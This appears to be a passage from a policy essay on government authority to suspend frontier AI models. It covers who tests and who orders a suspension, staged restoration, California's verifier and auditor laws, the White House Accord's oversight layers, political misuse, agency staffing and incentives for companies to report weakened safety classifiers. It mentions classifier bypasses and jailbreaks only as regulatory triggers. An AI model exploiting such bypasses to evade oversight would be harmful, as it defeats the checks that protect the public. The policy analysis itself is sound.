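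Neither bill requires an independent test before an order ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who issued the order also decides whether the company has met the order's conditions. That official may be reluctant to admit that the order was unnecessary, or too eager to end an unpopular one. The law should require testers from outside both the company and the issuing office to check the repair and publish their conclusion. They should also have a deadline, since a slow test would prolong the suspension.

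The model can return to service in stages while the tests continue. Perez describes the staged restoration of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a structured reopening, something that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. A law could make staged return the norm, restoring access first to vetted users, then to a limited number of ordinary customers, then to everyone. The authority would state in advance which test results would move the model forward or back a stage.

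The authority would also need a way to act again if the repair failed. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order against substantially the same use of a model unless the facts are "materially different". This rightly prevents Commerce from issuing consecutive 45-day orders that no court can review. A new bypass of the repaired classifier would probably count as a materially different fact. It is less clear whether the old bypass would count if it began to work again, so the bill should state that a failed repair is enough for a new order.

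## Keeping the authority independent and competent

In Washington, CAISI tests frontier models but cannot restrict them. That power belongs to BIS, which is not mainly a testing agency. When Commerce suspended Fable 5, the public could not tell whether the department's testers thought the model was dangerous. A new emergency power would have the same weakness unless the law also specifies who examines the model, who gives the order, and who controls the funding and jobs of each.

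### Who tests and who gives the order

The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would supply information on threats. The Council prefers CAISI to the National Security Agency as the lead evaluator because testing by a standards body under public agreements is more transparent than a classified process. It also wants Congress to write this division of work into law.

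This rule would have improved the Fable 5 decision, because BIS would have needed CAISI's opinion of the safeguards before acting. But CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted an order could press CAISI's director to write the finding. This is a realistic worry because the administration had already told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. The rule would also give CAISI a veto, so BIS could do nothing if CAISI's evaluators missed a danger or nobody was available on a Saturday night. The law could reduce both problems by letting CAISI make a provisional finding within a day, on less evidence than a long suspension would need, and by forbidding the secretary to edit it.

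The table compares this proposal with the alternatives.

| Design | Who tests the model | Who can stop it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI finding, BIS order | CAISI | BIS | Taxpayers |
| One new federal agency | The agency | The agency | Depends on the law |
| California commission, as in the 2026 ballot initiative | The commission and evaluators it certifies | The commission, by emergency order | AI companies, through fees |
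| Court | Experts for each side | A judge | Taxpayers and the parties |
| Private verifiers under state licence | The verifiers | Nobody, unless an authority acts on their report | The companies they assess |

A single agency wouldn't have to wait for another office's finding, but it would judge its own evidence and might be easier for the industry to influence. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies want a regulator for AI alone, immunity from laws against collusion and an end to state AI laws, all of which would free them from the law that binds other businesses. Her objection is strong if the new agency replaces the FTC and the state attorneys general, but much weaker if it works alongside them.

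The California initiative would have created an independent commission with seven appointed members, who would need expertise in fields such as AI safety or corporate governance. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimates that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay up to 0.5% of their California revenue to fund it, and some violations could bring fines of up to 20% of that revenue. The commission would not depend on the legislature for its budget, although its income would fall if AI companies left the state. The initiative has not produced a commission, and two weeks after the November election, Governor Newsom's experts were still recommending that the state acquire a shutdown power.

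Judges are more independent of companies and presidents than any agency is likely to be, but they have no laboratory and must wait for someone to sue. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that nonprofits asked a California court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies. The court will have to rely on evidence from the two sides or from an expert it appoints. It could more easily review an agency's finding than discover for itself that a classifier has weakened.

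The division between CAISI and BIS is probably the best starting point for the United States, because both bodies already exist and a judge could review their written record. It would work only if CAISI's director had real protection from the secretary.

### Who chooses and pays the verifiers

Private verifiers could add to a small agency's testing capacity. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law.

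GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an applicant for designation as a verifier to show that it has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and keeps its operations and management independent of the companies it assesses. The state must create a procedure to suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

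The law doesn't require AI companies to hire a verifier. A company may still want to, because a court can consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from the model. That gives the company a reason to choose the verifier most likely to approve its model.

Verifiers also propose their own tests when they apply. The California Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill in which a state commission set a minimum standard and an advanced one, but the final law dropped the commission. In November, Newsom's experts recommended that the state set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifying body itself, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in 2025. Fathom's interest in certifying is a reason for the state to write the standards, though it doesn't make the law a bad one.

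AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling compliance audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company they are auditing. Earlier versions would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. Under the final rule, an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job at the company days later. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

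The laws gave the agency until 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers and until 2029 to open the register. California has brought those deadlines forward to May and December 2027, but that is still too late for either scheme to help with a safeguard that weakens this winter.

A verifier whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants another contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, so the pressure can't come from fees alone. An evaluator also needs access to models, staff and records, and a company can refuse that access next time.

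Newsom's experts therefore want California to license verifiers and to consider having state officials assign evaluations to them. A company could pay a set fee into a public fund, and the state could draw a verifier at random from those with the right skills.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then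 polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. An assessment of an AI model that changes every week would also be harder to recheck than a reading of a chimney's emissions.

Assigning verifiers to companies would be difficult at first because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only three qualify, a company will repeatedly get the same verifiers, and choosing them at random will do little to stop them from wanting to stay on good terms with it. The state would also have to give the assigned verifier a legal right of access, because otherwise the company could still control what the verifier saw.

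### What the White House Accord lets outsiders see

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on outside evaluators but leaves the companies in charge of them. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

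An outsider could learn a lot this way, including whether a classifier has stopped working. But the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and agree with it on the tests. The evaluator reports to the company's board. If the board decided a weakened safeguard was acceptable, the Accord would give the evaluator no way to overrule it.

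The Accord is not legally enforceable, but it allows its measures to become law later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. The agreement therefore doesn't cover Amazon, whose cloud some customers use to access Claude.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. But they couldn't veto a decision to loosen a classifier, and either company could end its arrangement. Newsom asked his advisers whether California should require large developers to host state-designated verifiers. Such a law would be more useful if it let the verifiers report a danger to an authority without the company's consent.

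### Preventing selective enforcement

An official who can suspend a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic violated the company's constitutional rights. Even the threat of suspension may be enough to make a company drop a lawsuit, praise the president or build a product it had refused to build. State officials have political interests too. CalMatters notes that Newsom, who promoted his experts' plan in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation, is widely expected to run for president.

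On 4 October, Trump announced a new federal body for AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's announcement gave the Force no authority over companies, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out.

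*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Force had told AI laboratories to report incidents. A request from the White House carries weight even without a law behind it. In early November the Force's vice-chair, Emil Michael, promised to publish within a week or two a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would clarify existing duties but wouldn't add a power to suspend a model.

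The Force matters more for independence because of its members. Andrew Ferguson sits on it while the FTC, which he chairs, investigates Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael, also a member, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and his department has been in court against Anthropic. Their membership makes interference in a case easier and suspicion more reasonable, though it doesn't show that either man has interfered.

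The Justice Department has its own AI task force, led by two senior officials. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. This could stop two offices from duplicating work, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a friendly company.

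Laws often give an authority's leaders fixed terms so that a president cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. That protection has proved weak in the United States. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress should therefore not rely on fixed terms alone.

Published reasons are harder to evade, because a judge, a journalist or a rival company can compare them with the evidence. The criteria behind them also need to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to release the framework the government uses to review new models. If the criteria stay secret, a company can't tell whether the government has treated it more harshly than a competitor.

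The law could also require the authority to treat similar models equally. After restricting one model because of an attack, the authority would have to try the same attack on other models of similar ability and publish the results within, say, ten days. If two models gave an attacker the same help, it would have to restrict both or explain why it treated them differently. In the Fable 5 case, this rule would have forced Commerce to answer Anthropic's claim that less capable models could do the same things. The comparison should come after an urgent order, because otherwise the most dangerous model would stay on sale while the authority tested the others.

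The main argument against so much independence is that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for a security decision. If an unelected commission left a model on sale and attackers used it to shut down a power grid, voters could not remove the commissioners. The president also receives secret intelligence and has to deal with the foreign governments whose citizens lose access, while an expert in testing classifiers has no special knowledge of intelligence or diplomacy.

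This is a good reason to let an elected government, or an official who answers to it, decide whether to act, but not to let politicians decide what the tests found. CAISI could report how much help a jailbreak gives, and the commerce secretary could then judge whether the danger justified the disruption. A secretary who relied on secret intelligence could show it to a judge in private. The government would still be responsible for the decision, but it could not present a political choice as a technical result.

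### Staff, money and computing power

An independent authority that can't test a model has to rely on the word of either the company or its critics. CAISI has $10 million a year, and UK AISI has around $80 million. If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year, CAISI could pay for about 33 people and AISI for about 270, with nothing left for computing. An emergency rota with four evaluators on duty around the clock would take about 20 people, allowing for holidays and sickness, which is more than half of CAISI's staff in this example.

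In 2025 California expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year just on enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). CAISI has about the same amount to evaluate the world's most capable models.

In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote research or the use of AI. Pour Demain's target of 160 people for general-purpose models alone gives a better idea of the staffing gap. The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three, while AISI has no legal powers but probably the most technical depth.

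Testing AI agents, which may each work for hours, takes more computing power than asking a chatbot 1,000 questions. The British government promised AISI priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. AISI can use the machine to run open-weight models and analyse results, but a closed model normally stays on its provider's servers. Under the promises that followed the Fable 5 order, CAISI is to receive some of Anthropic's computing power for research. This is useful, but a company could provide less after a critical finding. Companies should therefore have a legal duty to provide computing time for safety tests, as with access to records, and the authority should choose how to use it.

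More money won't quickly give an authority more experts, because the few who exist can earn much more at the laboratories. An authority can borrow some from universities or private verifiers, but it needs enough permanent staff to recognise a poor evaluation. It also needs a leader, and CAISI has no permanent director, which makes it harder for the centre to recruit and to resist pressure from above.

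### When a report can be used against the company

Even a well-funded authority depends partly on what companies tell it. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. This is the main drawback of the Council's own proposal, under which CAISI's findings would trigger BIS orders but companies would still choose whether to give CAISI access to their models.

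Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company discovers that its classifier has weakened. If it tells the authority, there is a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost it $200 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $20 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the authority finds out anyway, suspends the model and adds a $1 million fine, so the expected cost of silence is about $10 million.

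Waiving the fine for companies that report wouldn't change this, because the company is afraid of the suspension. The authority would instead have to raise its chance of discovering the problem to about 10%, raise the fine for concealment above $200 million, or cut the chance that an honest report leads to suspension below about 5%.

The Atlantic Council proposes review thresholds that do not depend on what companies disclose voluntarily. CAISI would choose which models to test based on their capabilities or number of users, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by saying nothing. Regular tests would also make concealment riskier.

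Aviation offers a way to make reporting safer. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines can also avoid a fine if they report a violation before the agency learns of it, stop it at once and fix the cause.

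An AI authority could similarly promise not to fine a company that reported a weakened safeguard within 72 hours and preserved the evidence. It could also promise to use the mildest measure that would work, which would reduce companies' fear of suspension. It should never promise to leave a dangerous model on sale, and the protection should not cover a company that hid test results or loosened a safeguard despite knowing the danger.

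Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies make frontier models, and the technical details of a jailbreak may identify the model. A separate body could receive the reports, warn other developers and pass only urgent dangers to the enforcement agency. Engineers would probably speak more freely to it than to BIS. For now, the Super Intelligence Force has asked for reports and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan. After that warning, a company unsure whether a problem counts as an incident may think it safer to ask its lawyers.
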